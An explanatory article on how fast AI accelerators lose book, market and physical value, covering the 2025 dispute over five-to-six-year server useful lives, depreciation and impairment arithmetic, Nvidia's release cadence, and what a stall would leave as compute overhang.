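# How fast AI chips lose their value, and what would be left of the installed stock after a stall

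## What it means for an AI chip to lose value

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence (AI). Companies buy accelerators by the million to train AI models and run them for customers. The large cloud companies spread the cost of their AI servers over five or six years. Nvidia, the leading designer of accelerators, brings out a new generation about every year, and critics say a chip is worth having for only two or three years. Investors care how long the chips keep their value because the answer changes reported profits. People who work on AI safety care because, if progress in AI stopped for a while and the chips lost their planned use, the machines might still be ready for a sudden restart, or they might be scrap by then.

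### Chips, servers and racks

The two best-known kinds of accelerator are the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia sells, and the tensor processing unit (TPU), which Google designs for itself. Both do many calculations in parallel, mainly matrix multiplication, the operation that AI models repeat most often. They do this work orders of magnitude faster than an ordinary processor (CPU).

An AI server is a computer that houses several accelerators along with CPUs, memory and network links, and a rack is a cabinet of such servers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a paper by Bank of Italy economists (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), takes Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 as the typical recent rack. This rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, occupies less than a square metre of floor and costs about $3 million, or roughly $41,700 per GPU with the rest of the rack's cost included. Land,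 building, electrical systems, cooling and other items add $1.5 million per rack. A new chip generation doesn't reduce the land's value and has little effect on the building's, so the disagreement over how fast AI hardware loses value is mostly about the $3 million rack.

### What the accounts record

A company that buys a server pays for it at once, but it does not charge the whole cost against that year's profit. It spreads the cost over the server's useful life, a number of years that the company estimates for itself. The usual method is straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year:

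yearly charge = (cost − resale value at the end) ÷ useful life

A $40,000 chip with a useful life of six years and no resale value has a depreciation charge of $6,667 a year. If the company expects to sell the chip for $4,000 after six years, the annual charge falls to $6,000. If it expects the chip to last only three years and then be worthless, the charge doubles to $13,333.

Book value is the part of the cost that the company has not yet recorded as an expense. After three years, the chip depreciated over six years has a book value of $20,000 and the chip depreciated over three years has a book value of zero, even though they could be the same model in the same rack. The useful life is a forecast, and changing it doesn't affect cash because the company already paid for the chip when it bought it.

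### Book value, market value and physical capacity

A chip's market value is what it rents or sells for today. This depends on what a new owner could still earn from it, which is the future rent minus power and other running costs. Its physical capacity is the number of calculations per second it can still do. People use "value" to mean either of these, or book value, and this causes much of the confusion about ageing AI chips.

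Suppose the $40,000 chip earns $16,000 above its running costs in its first year. Newer chips then push rental prices down, and it earns $11,000 in the second year, $7,000 in the third, $4,000 in the fourth, $2,000 in the fifth and nothing in the sixth. These earnings are invented. Ignoring interest, a buyer would pay the sum of the chip's remaining earnings.

| End of year | Book value | Market value | Speed, relative to new |
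|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | $40,000 | 100% |
| 1 | $33,333 | $24,000 | 100% |
| 2 | $26,667 | $13,000 | 100% |
| 3 | $20,000 | $6,000 | 100% |
| 4 | $13,333 | $2,000 | 100% |
| 5 | $6,667 | $0 | 100% |
| 6 | $0 | $0 | 100% |

By the end of the third year, the chip's book value is more than three times its market value, the kind of gap critics of long useful lives have in mind. Two years later its market value is zero, though it still multiplies matrices as fast as it did when it arrived.

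The last column assumes that the chip keeps working. Carpinelli and colleagues mention the concern that extreme heat makes GPUs fail sooner, but failure rates are an engineering matter and can't be inferred from prices or balance sheets. A chip's market value can also exceed its book value. Owners can move older chips to less demanding tasks, as the same economists point out, so a company may still collect rent from a chip it has written down to zero. Market value can even rise if demand grows faster than supply.

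The usual unit for adding up physical capacity across chip generations is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, converts every chip at its peak rated speed in 8-bit operations per second, so a chip with twice the H100's rating counts as two. By May 2026 the world had around 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The unit ignores price, so an H100 counts as one whether it would sell for $40,000 or $400. But it also leaves out memory and power consumption, which both affect whether anyone would want to run the chip.

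### Stalls and stranded compute

A stall here means a period in which larger training runs stop bringing worthwhile gains. Companies might keep buying AI chips to serve customers with their existing models, or they might cancel their orders. The amount of hardware in place a few years later would differ enormously between the two cases.

Stranded compute, or stranded computing power, means accelerators that have lost their planned use and no longer earn enough to justify what their owners paid. The Bank of Italy economists' figures give a sense of how far earnings would have to fall. In October 2025 cloud companies quoted rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for an NVL72 rack. The economists put its running costs at about $190,000 a year and conclude that the owner recovers the full $4.5 million outlay in about a year. List prices overstate earnings, since large customers negotiate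 discounts and some capacity sits idle, but rent is still far higher than running costs.

Now suppose rents collapsed to $600,000 a year. The rack would clear $410,000 a year and take eleven years to earn back $4.5 million. Any investor would consider it stranded, but its owner would give up $410,000 a year by switching it off, so stranded compute can stay in use.

### Where the worry about an overhang comes from

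The idea of a compute overhang is older than the present boom. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) responded to a then-popular argument that cheap hardware would soon bring human-level AI, and after that an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Sandberg summarized the response in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), saying that if such an explosion happens at all, an early one is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one. Salamon (2011) described the mechanism. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving while researchers work on the software, and by the time they succeed there may be enough hardware to run AI far faster than human thought.

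AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for them arrives. Many more such systems would then follow the first almost at once. If the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, powerful AI starts out expensive and rare.

A later version of the worry concerns a deliberate pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes a thought experiment in which a policy bans all progress in AI capabilities for five years and is then lifted completely. Hardware improves during the ban, so when it ends developers can immediately train with far more compute than before, and capabilities jump back towards the old trend. The post looks for the same pattern in other technologies and finds no examples. This is a reason for some doubt about the whole idea,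 though the lack of a precedent is fairly weak evidence about machines that would already be in data centres.

"Compute overhang" has several meanings. *Taboo compute overhang*, a forum post, reports that researchers use the term inconsistently, and that the most common answer among the writer's friends was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls this definition useless, because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods. It prefers to define overhang as how far the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses nearly the same idea and measures it in factors of ten of training compute. The forum post adds that forecasts should be based on how much hardware a lab uses and could use, not on the world supply.

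Compute overhang here means computing power already in place that someone could quickly redirect to a larger AI effort once there is a reason to. Stranded chips can be part of it, and so can chips that earn good money serving customers, if their owner decides to divert them. A stranded chip adds much less if it sits in a warehouse or is one of a few hundred in a small company's server room, because nobody could quickly join it to a large training run.

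Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which the United States and China would halt progress in AI software from about 2030 while computing power kept growing. Under the plan's figures, the stock of compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project also estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, after two tenfold increases, an explosion that would have taken a year would be about 25 times faster and take about two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, after four tenfold increases, the explosion would be about 600 times faster and take less than a day.

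How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, grants that someone already 99 percent sure of extinction loses little from a faster explosion. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented any explosion, the extra hardware creates a new danger. The arithmetic also depends on the fivefold estimate, which nobody has tested and which the 2040 figure extrapolates across four orders of magnitude.

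In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so a hundredfold increase makes research ten times faster, compared with Forethought's figure of 25. Compute in the scenario doubles every six months, and a lab at full speed uses half of its compute to make models more capable. A lab that starts a year late has four times the compute, so it can follow the same path with one eighth of its chips and use much of the rest for safety research. Whether an overhang is dangerous or helpful therefore depends partly on who holds it and how they use the spare capacity.

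### Would the hardware drain away or build up?

Two claims about what a stall would leave behind conflict. One is that obsolescence shrinks the overhang, because chips are worth having for only two or three years, so little would be left to restart with after a few years. The other is that the hardware stays usable and accumulates, so a longer stall would lead to a bigger jump when it ends.

The two or three years in the first claim come from the argument about market value. But the overhang shrinks only when chips break or their owners remove them, and a low price alone causes neither. Falling value affects the overhang through what owners do in response. An owner has a reason to switch off a chip that earns less than its power and upkeep cost, and an owner who needs space and electricity for newer chips has a reason to scrap old ones.

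The word "accumulates" is a weak point in the second claim, because a stock of chips grows only while purchases exceed removals. Forethought's figures assume continued growth because the plan under discussion calls for it. In Gan's model, compute grows at a fixed rate set outside the model, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same model, states this assumption directly: "Installed compute keeps growing whatever the lab does." That is reasonable if one lab or treaty pauses research while customers keep paying. A stall caused by disappointment with AI could also end chip purchases, and then the stock could at best hold steady.

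Gan's square-root rule gives an idea of how chip losses would affect research speed. If compute had grown fourfold over a year, a lab that put its usual half of compute into research would restart at twice its old speed. If half the chips had been lost during a stall and none replaced, it would restart about 30 percent slower than before.

A stall in chip buying is still hypothetical. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had more than $210 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). As of 30 October, the four expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. The top of that range had fallen by $5 billion since July because other companies were late delivering capacity to Microsoft. Bank of America thinks spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, which would leave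 them with a negative cash flow of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

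## The 2025 dispute over five-to-six-year useful lives

Four companies expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, which they will deduct from their reported profits over many years. The deduction each year depends on the useful lives they choose. In late 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, publicly accused the largest technology companies of overstating their profits by assuming that AI servers last too long. By then the companies had been lengthening those useful lives for five years, although Amazon had recently shortened some of its.

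### From three years to six

In January 2020 Amazon began depreciating its servers over four years instead of three. According to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), Amazon had found that servers kept earning money after their third year. New processors were improving more slowly, and its customers' needs were varied enough to keep older servers in use. Other large cloud companies followed, and the assumed useful lives kept getting longer.

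| Company | Took effect | Change in useful life | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2022 | Servers from 4 to 5 years, network equipment from 5 to 6 | 2022 net loss $2.8 billion smaller |
| Microsoft | July 2022 | Servers and network equipment from 4 to 6 years | About $3.7 billion more operating income in the next fiscal year (forecast) |
| Alphabet | January 2023 | Servers from 4 to 6 years, network equipment from 5 to 6 | 2023 net income $3.0 billion higher |
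| CoreWeave | January 2023 | Data-centre computing equipment from 5 to 6 years | 2023 expenses $20 million lower |
| Amazon | January 2024 | Servers from 5 to 6 years | 2024 net income $2.5 billion higher |
| Amazon | January 2025 | Some servers and network equipment from 6 to 5 years | 2025 net income $1.0 billion lower |
| Meta | January 2025 | Most servers and network assets from 4–5 to 5.5 years | 2025 net income $2.59 billion higher |

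In September 2025, *The Economist* listed Oracle with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta as companies that had lengthened the useful lives they assume for their servers, according to Roytburg (2025), in *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*.

The companies gave similar reasons for the longer lives. Amazon credited its 2022 change to "continuous improvements in our hardware, software, and data center designs", in a filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to other companies, gave nearly the same reason a year later. According to some accounts, CoreWeave moved from four years to six, but its *2025 Annual Report* gives the earlier figure as five. The $20 million it saved in 2023 was small beside the other amounts because the company was still small. Its yearly spending on property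 and equipment has since grown from $2.9 billion to $10.3 billion, so an extra year of useful life would now save it far more.

Most of these changes came before AI chips dominated server spending, as SiliconANGLE points out. Companies without giant AI fleets also made them. Hudson Labs lists the IT services firm Kyndryl and the smaller cloud companies DigitalOcean and Fastly, which all went from five years to six. The lengthening therefore probably did not begin as a way to hide the cost of AI. The timing also means that the six-year figure rests largely on experience with ordinary servers. When the companies adopted it, nobody had yet run a large fleet of modern AI chips for six years. CoreWeave's six years is at the long end for specialist AI clouds, as Lambda uses five and Nebius four.

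### Amazon and Meta move in opposite directions

On 1 January 2025 Amazon cut the useful life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, a year after raising it to six for its servers. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the change to an "increased pace of technology development", especially in AI. Amazon was citing obsolescence; it did not claim that the machines were breaking sooner, and it did not identify which ones were affected. The rest stayed at six years, and at the end of 2025 Amazon's stated range for this equipment was "five to six years", according to edgar.tools, a site that reproduces company filings.

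The shorter life added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation in 2025. Hudson Labs gives the amounts for the first three quarters as $217 million, $280 million and $392 million, which leaves about $510 million for the fourth. The extra quarterly charge more than doubled over the year as Amazon kept adding servers. Amazon also took an accelerated write-down on servers because six years had proved too long, according to Behind the Balance Sheet, an investment newsletter.

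On the same day, Meta lengthened the useful life of most of its servers and network assets from four to five years to 5.5. According to Meta's annual report, quoted in Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*, the change reduced 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised net income by $2.59 billion. The added income was about 4 percent of Meta's total for the year, which Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* puts at $60.5 billion.

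In calculating these effects, Amazon included equipment it bought during 2025, while Meta counted only equipment already in service at the end of 2024. The longer life also lowered depreciation on any servers Meta added in 2025, so Meta's full benefit was probably larger than $2.92 billion.

Amazon and Meta moved in opposite directions but ended up closer together. Annual depreciation on a $100,000 server is $20,000 over five years, $18,182 over 5.5 years and $16,667 over six. The remaining half-year difference is easy to explain. Under US accounting rules, each company estimates how long it will use its own equipment, and National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) notes that workloads, cooling and data-centre design can justify different estimates for similar hardware. Amazon rents servers to customers who can ask for newer ones, while Meta uses its chips itself, for tasks such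 as ranking advertisements, and can decide when an old one is no longer good enough.

Critics can cite Amazon's decision to shorten server lives, but Amazon still expects to use the affected servers for five years, much longer than two or three.

The changes that the press reported in 2026 were again extensions, but for assets other than AI chips. Meta extended the useful life of some non-AI servers to seven years, according to CTech, an Israeli technology news site. This suggests that Meta expects ordinary servers to stay useful for longer than AI servers, or at least finds seven years easier to defend for them. According to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*, published in Russian in the autumn, Microsoft extended the useful life of its offices and data-centre buildings from 15 years to 25. PYMNTS had reported the extension in July under a headline that could be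 read as referring to servers, *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026). A building can house several generations of chips, so its useful life is a poor guide to theirs.

### Burry's charge

Burry made his accusation on X on 10 November 2025, calling the stretching of useful lives "one of the most common frauds in the modern era". He estimated that big technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Roytburg reports that, by Burry's estimate, this would inflate reported profits by 26.9 percent at Oracle and 20.8 percent at Meta.

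The estimate depends on how long the chips remain worth having. Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge*, a German account of the post, says Burry assumed a product cycle of two to three years for Nvidia's chips and servers. He argued that a company buying much more of such equipment should not lengthen the useful life it assumes for it. National Law Review describes the same two to three years as a hardware replacement cycle.

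Chips can stay in use after newer ones come out, just as most people keep a phone for more than a year even though phone makers release new models annually. If Nvidia's release schedule alone determined useful life, the right figure would be about one year, which Burry didn't propose. His argument also depends on owners no longer wanting the old chips soon after the new ones arrive.

If one accepts the short life, Burry didn't need extravagant spending forecasts to reach $176 billion. For the first three years, annual depreciation under a three-year life exceeds that under a six-year life by a sixth of a server's price. Servers and network equipment make up about 60 percent of Alphabet's technical infrastructure, according to edgar.tools (2026). If the same share of $720 billion in capital spending goes on such equipment in 2026, that is $432 billion of hardware. With full-year charges, the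 difference is $72 billion a year, or $216 billion by the end of 2028. Compared with a five-year life, the total is $173 billion. Both totals count only purchases made in 2026.

In September 2025, *The Economist* had estimated that three-year lives would reduce the five companies' annual pre-tax profits by $26 billion, or about 8 percent, and that two-year lives would reduce them by twice as much. Burry's total averages nearly $59 billion a year. *The Economist*'s estimate covered equipment the companies already owned, while Burry's covered years in which they would own much more.

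Other critics went further than Burry. Richard Jarc, an analyst at Uncovered Alpha, told investors that the chips' economic life was closer to one or two years, partly because he thinks they wear out quickly. Jim Morrow, founder of the investment firm Callodine Capital, argued that old chips keep working but lose their economic value when faster ones appear. Morrow has no investments that depend on technology shares rising, and Roytburg notes that he would benefit if investors valued those shares less. Chris Brightman, an investment manager, renewed the argument in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he compared the chips with steel mills and railway tracks, which their owners depreciated over 40 to 45 years.

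Morrow also complained about chips that sit in finished data centres waiting for an electricity connection. He said that $35 billion of idle GPUs costs a billion dollars of depreciation a month, which implies a useful life of 35 months. That may be a fair estimate of lost market value, but in the accounts depreciation begins only when equipment enters service. A chip that waits a year for power starts its six-year accounting life when it is already a year old, so Morrow's example supports a stronger criticism of the accounts than the one he made. At the end of 2025 Alphabet had $78.6 billion of assets not yet in service, nearly a third of its net property and equipment, though the total covers more than chips.

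### How Nvidia and others replied

In a November 2025 memo that named Burry, Nvidia said its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they have observed how long the chips last and how much work they do. National Law Review cites a CNBC report for this. If customers have seen chips stay busy for four years or more, that is evidence against a two-year life. Their choice of a four-to-six-year schedule is not evidence in itself, because that is the practice Burry was objecting to. Nvidia also has an interest in long estimates, since a $40,000 chip looks much cheaper to a buyer who expects to use it for six years.

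SiliconANGLE explains how a chip might stay useful for that long. Its owner trains large models on it for the first two years, uses it to answer customers' requests in real time for the next two, and then moves it to work that can wait, such as overnight batch processing. A chip that newer ones replace in one task can still be used for another. The article predicts that the large cloud companies will settle on five years, a year less than most of them now use. Many of the companies under discussion sponsor the article's publisher, though this conclusion isn't especially convenient for them.

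Jarc objects to this kind of argument because demand for old chips may not last. He accepts that Nvidia's H100 was still in heavy use three years after its release, but thinks this was largely because a handful of companies were using investors' money to sell computing below cost. If so, a stall that frightened investors could reduce demand for both old and new chips. Evidence from years of high demand is not conclusive about how the chips would fare after such a stall.

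CoreWeave's case for a six-year useful life rests partly on its contracts. The company says in its *2025 Annual Report* that committed customers sign for one to six years and typically have to pay whether or not they use the capacity. The customer therefore bears any fall in rental prices during the contract. When a three-year contract ends, however, a chip depreciated over six years still has half its cost on the books, and CoreWeave must find someone to rent it at the market price then. The contracts also protect CoreWeave only if its customers pay, and one customer supplied 67 percent of its revenue in 2025.

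The accusation of fraud is the weakest part of Burry's case. US accounting rules treat a new useful life as a change in an estimate, which a company should make when it learns that its equipment will last longer or shorter in service than expected. The company must be able to support the new figure, and auditors can challenge it. The companies in the table announced their changes and disclosed the effect on profit. If their forecasts were mistaken, their profits would be misleading, but a mistaken forecast alone is not fraud.

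Outsiders do have trouble checking the forecasts. Mint reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle don't show depreciation as a separate line in their income statements but spread it among other expenses, each in its own way. A new US standard will require them to report it separately, but for most companies it doesn't take effect until 2028, the last year of Burry's forecast.

The dispute was still going in November 2026, when Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told a conference that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, the accounting scholar Rajgopal (2026) thinks that both sides treat separate questions as one. An old chip that still works doesn't prove that its owner spread the cost over the right number of years, and a company could choose a reasonable useful life for a chip that never earns enough to justify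 the money tied up in it.

### Three-year and six-year lives compared

Suppose the technology companies buy servers for $100 billion, $150 billion and $225 billion in three successive years, and then stop. They record a full year's depreciation in the year each purchase arrives, and the servers have no resale value at the end of their useful lives. Depreciation in the third year is ($100 billion + $150 billion + $225 billion) ÷ 3, or $158.3 billion, if the servers have a three-year life, and half that if they have a six-year life.

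| Year | Purchases ($ billion) | Charge with a three-year life | Charge with a six-year life | Cumulative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 150 | 83.3 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| 3 | 225 | 158.3 | 79.2 | 137.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 125.0 | 79.2 | 183.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 75.0 | 79.2 | 179.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 79.2 | 100.0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Total | 475 | 475 | 475 | |

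By the end of year three, the companies using a six-year life have reported $137.5 billion more pre-tax profit than those on the shorter schedule. This doesn't make them richer, because both groups bought the same $475 billion of servers and made the same payments to Nvidia. The extra profit keeps growing for one more year and then reverses. In year six, companies on the shorter schedule have no depreciation left, while those on the six-year schedule still have charges of $79.2 billion for servers bought during the boom.

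The reversal depends on purchases falling. If the companies kept buying $225 billion of servers every year, the annual charge would reach $225 billion under either schedule, in year five with three-year lives and in year eight with six-year lives. From then on, annual reported profits would be the same under both schedules. But the cumulative difference would remain at $337.5 billion, held on the balance sheet as extra book value under the longer life. A company whose purchases keep growing reports higher profits every year under the longer life. When purchases slow down, the longer life lowers reported profits instead, and this may well happen when revenue is disappointing too.

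Even if only the timing of the charges is at stake, it matters because investors often judge a company by this year's profit and project it forward. During a boom, assuming too long a useful life makes the business look more profitable than it is, and people who buy shares on that basis pay too much. The delayed charges then fall on whoever owns the shares later.

A long useful life also doesn't keep depreciation down forever. Depreciation at Amazon's cloud business rose from $2.8 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $7.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or from 11 to 19 percent of sales, according to Hudson Labs. The operating margin was a little under 38 percent in both quarters, so Amazon has so far absorbed the increase. Forecasts that CTech cites put annual depreciation at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta above $430 billion within five years.

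When a company shortens a chip's useful life midway, it spreads the remaining cost over fewer years. After two years, the $40,000 chip with a six-year life has a book value of $26,667 and four annual charges of $6,667 left. If its owner then cuts the total life to five years, the charge rises to $8,889 a year for three years. If the owner cuts it to three years, the whole $26,667 is charged in the next year. The owner doesn't revise the profits it has already reported, so a company that adopted Burry's view late would report higher profits in the early years and then a sudden large charge.

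The choice of useful life affects cash only if a contract ties payments to depreciation. Fortune (2025) reports that CoreWeave's debt has such terms, with payments that increase as its depreciation expense rises. Some analysts thought an honest schedule would write off CoreWeave's chips within three years instead of the stated six. Adopting that schedule could therefore increase CoreWeave's debt payments, which gives it a stronger reason to prefer the longer life than Amazon or Meta has.

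### Front-loaded schedules

Burry and the companies mostly argued about the number of years, but depreciation also depends on how the cost is spread across those years. Straight-line depreciation charges the same amount each year, which fits a machine that is equally useful throughout its life. Many AI chips probably earn more in their first year than in their sixth, even if their owner keeps them for all six. US rules permit any systematic and rational method, including ones that charge more in the early years, and National Law Review calls straight-line an industry convention.

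Sum-of-years-digits is a common front-loaded method. For a six-year life, add the numbers from one to six, which gives 21. The first year takes 6/21 of the cost, the next takes 5/21, and so on down to 1/21. In general:

charge in a given year = cost × years of life left at its start ÷ (1 + 2 + … + useful life)

For the $40,000 chip, the charge is $11,429 in the first year and $1,905 in the sixth. The next table compares its book value under three schedules with the invented market values from the earlier example.

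| End of year | Six years, straight-line | Six years, sum-of-years-digits | Three years, straight-line | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33,333 | $28,571 | $26,667 | $24,000 |
| 2 | $26,667 | $19,048 | $13,333 | $13,000 |
| 3 | $20,000 | $11,429 | $0 | $6,000 |
| 4 | $13,333 | $5,714 | $0 | $2,000 |
| 5 | $6,667 | $1,905 | $0 | $0 |
| 6 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The three-year schedule tracks market value well for two years, but after the third year the chip's book value falls to zero while a buyer would still pay $6,000. Six-year straight-line is $14,000 above market value at that point. The front-loaded schedule stays above market value until the last year, but it comes much closer than six-year straight-line and also reflects that the chip still generates income after three years.

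Sum-of-years-digits depreciation over six years gives annual charges of $28.6, $66.7 and $119.0 billion on the purchases of $100, $150 and $225 billion. The three-year total is $214.3 billion, compared with $137.5 billion for six-year straight-line and $275 billion for three-year straight-line. Changing the depreciation method while keeping the six-year life therefore closes 56 percent of the gap between the two straight-line totals. Burry could be right that the companies charge too little in the early years even if they are right that they will use the chips for six years.

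How steep the depreciation schedule should be depends on how quickly a chip's earnings decline. National Law Review cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that H100 systems sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. A six-year straight-line schedule leaves half the cost on the books after three years, so the resale figure is strong evidence against that schedule only if the price was well below half. Book value isn't supposed to follow resale prices in any case. Rajgopal says depreciation should ideally match the benefit a company gets from its equipment, and for a company like Meta, which doesn't rent its chips out, the used price is only a cross-check on that benefit.

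### When a company has to write its chips down

An impairment, or write-down, is a one-off reduction in an asset's book value when a company no longer expects to recover that amount. US companies don't have to write equipment down just because its market price falls. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* sets out the usual procedure. If events suggest that the book value may not be recoverable, the company adds up all the cash it expects to get from the equipment, without discounting, so a dollar in three years counts as much as a dollar today. It writes the equipment down only if this total is less than the book value. In that case, it reduces the book value to fair value, roughly what a buyer would pay, and reports the difference as a loss.

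After three years on a six-year straight-line schedule, the $40,000 chip has a book value of $20,000. In the invented example, it will earn only another $6,000, so it fails the test and its owner has to write off $14,000.

If the owner instead expects the chip to earn $7,000 in each of the next three years, the $21,000 total exceeds the $20,000 book value, so the chip passes the test and is not written down. A buyer who wants a return for the wait and the risk might pay only $15,000 for it. If the owner lowers its forecast to $19,000, the chip fails. A buyer might then pay about $13,600, which makes the loss about $6,400, more than three times the $2,000 cut in expected earnings. Impairments therefore tend to come late and in big steps. International accounting rules discount the future cash, so they could require a write-down in the first case, where US rules do not.

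Companies usually apply the test to groups of assets, which delays write-downs further. Suppose a data centre holds old chips with a book value of $20 million that will earn $12 million, and new chips with a book value of $100 million that will earn $150 million. The old chips would fail by themselves, but the group passes because its expected earnings of $162 million exceed its book value of $120 million. Companies must judge which assets belong in a group, and these decisions will probably matter more as companies tie their hardware and software more closely together, according to Mondaq's *AI Is Reshaping Technology’s Capital Architecture And The Accounting Conversation Is Following*. Rajgopal adds that it is hard to say how much of Meta's cash a single chip brings in, because the chip earns it together with software, data and engineers.

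CoreWeave recorded no material impairments from 2023 to 2025. Amazon recorded about $1.3 billion of impairments in 2025, but the $610 million recorded in the fourth quarter related mainly to physical stores. The absence of large write-downs on AI chips is weak evidence that they were worth their book value, because a chip can be worth much less than that and still pass an impairment test.

A stall could lead many owners to revise their forecasts and write down their chips at the same time. After the $14,000 write-off, the three-year-old chip has a book value of $6,000, and its annual depreciation over the remaining three years falls from $6,667 to $2,000. The owner may have reported a terrible year, but the chip still runs at the same speed and costs the same to power, so the write-off itself is no reason to switch it off.

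## Annual chip releases and how fast older chips fall behind

Burry based his estimate of short chip lives on Nvidia's product cycle, so his argument depends on how often new chips arrive and how much better each one is. Nvidia used to release a new generation of data-centre chips about every two years, and in 2024 it promised one every year. A faster schedule doesn't necessarily mean faster improvement, because each generation could improve on the last by less than before.

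### From a two-year to a one-year cycle

On an earnings call in May 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that "we are on a one-year rhythm", CIO Dive reported. Nvidia had unveiled its Blackwell generation two months earlier. A few days after the call, Huang announced Blackwell Ultra for 2025 and Rubin for 2026 in Taipei (King and Savov, 2024). He planned to design a whole data centre at once and sell its parts on a yearly schedule, Caulfield reported in *‘Accelerate Everything,’ NVIDIA CEO Says Ahead of COMPUTEX* on Nvidia's blog.

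Nvidia's chip generations looked closer together than they were because the company had started to publish its plans much further ahead. It announced Rubin just months after Blackwell, before Blackwell had shipped, and customers would wait more than two years for Rubin. TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils next-generation Rubin AI chips* described the pace as faster even than yearly because the two announcements were so close together.

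| Generation | Nvidia announced it | Volume shipments |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (Ampere) | May 2020 | May 2020 |
| H100 (Hopper) | March 2022 | October 2022 |
| Blackwell | March 2024 | Around the start of 2025 |
| Blackwell Ultra | June 2024 | Second half of 2025 |
| Vera Rubin | June 2024 | August 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | June 2024 | Planned for 2027 |
| Feynman | March 2025 | Planned for 2028 |

"Volume shipments" is a loose term. In its results for the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia described Blackwell racks as in full-scale production, some months after the first large deliveries. Nvidia (2026) used nearly the same words for the Vera Rubin chips in March 2026, but customers only began to receive the systems in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*.

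Measured by shipments, the gap between major generations was 29 months from the A100 to the H100, about 27 from the H100 to Blackwell and about 19 from Blackwell to Rubin. The cycle has shortened by less than half. New architectures still arrive in even-numbered years, and Nvidia keeps a yearly pace by releasing an upgraded version in between, such as Blackwell Ultra. In its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia told investors that its GB300 system has the same architecture, size and electrical specifications as the earlier GB200. Hopper also had a mid-life upgrade, the H200, before anyone at Nvidia spoke of a yearly pace.

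Buyers switch quickly when an upgrade appears. By January 2026, the B300, the Blackwell Ultra chip, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10 percent, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Those are shares of new sales, and the H100s Nvidia had already sold were still installed.

### Rubin's first quarter and the next chips

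Nvidia's Rubin chips brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, their first with production shipments, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud already had Rubin racks running. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, called the rollout the fastest in Nvidia's history.

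Even so, other products brought in more than four-fifths of Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue. They included $2.4 billion of Hopper products shipped to China, four years after the H100's release. Export controls limit what else Nvidia can sell there, so these sales are weak evidence of what an unrestricted buyer would choose. But some chips with four-year-old designs are only now entering service.

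Huang presented Nvidia's next upgrade, Rubin Ultra, in March 2026 with a terabyte of memory and a new liquid-cooled rack, Kyber, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'*. In July the analyst firm SemiAnalysis said problems with a circuit board had delayed Kyber from 2027 to 2028, as James reported in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact but didn't address the Kyber delay, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (2026). In November Kress again called the roadmap "on track" in Nvidia's results.

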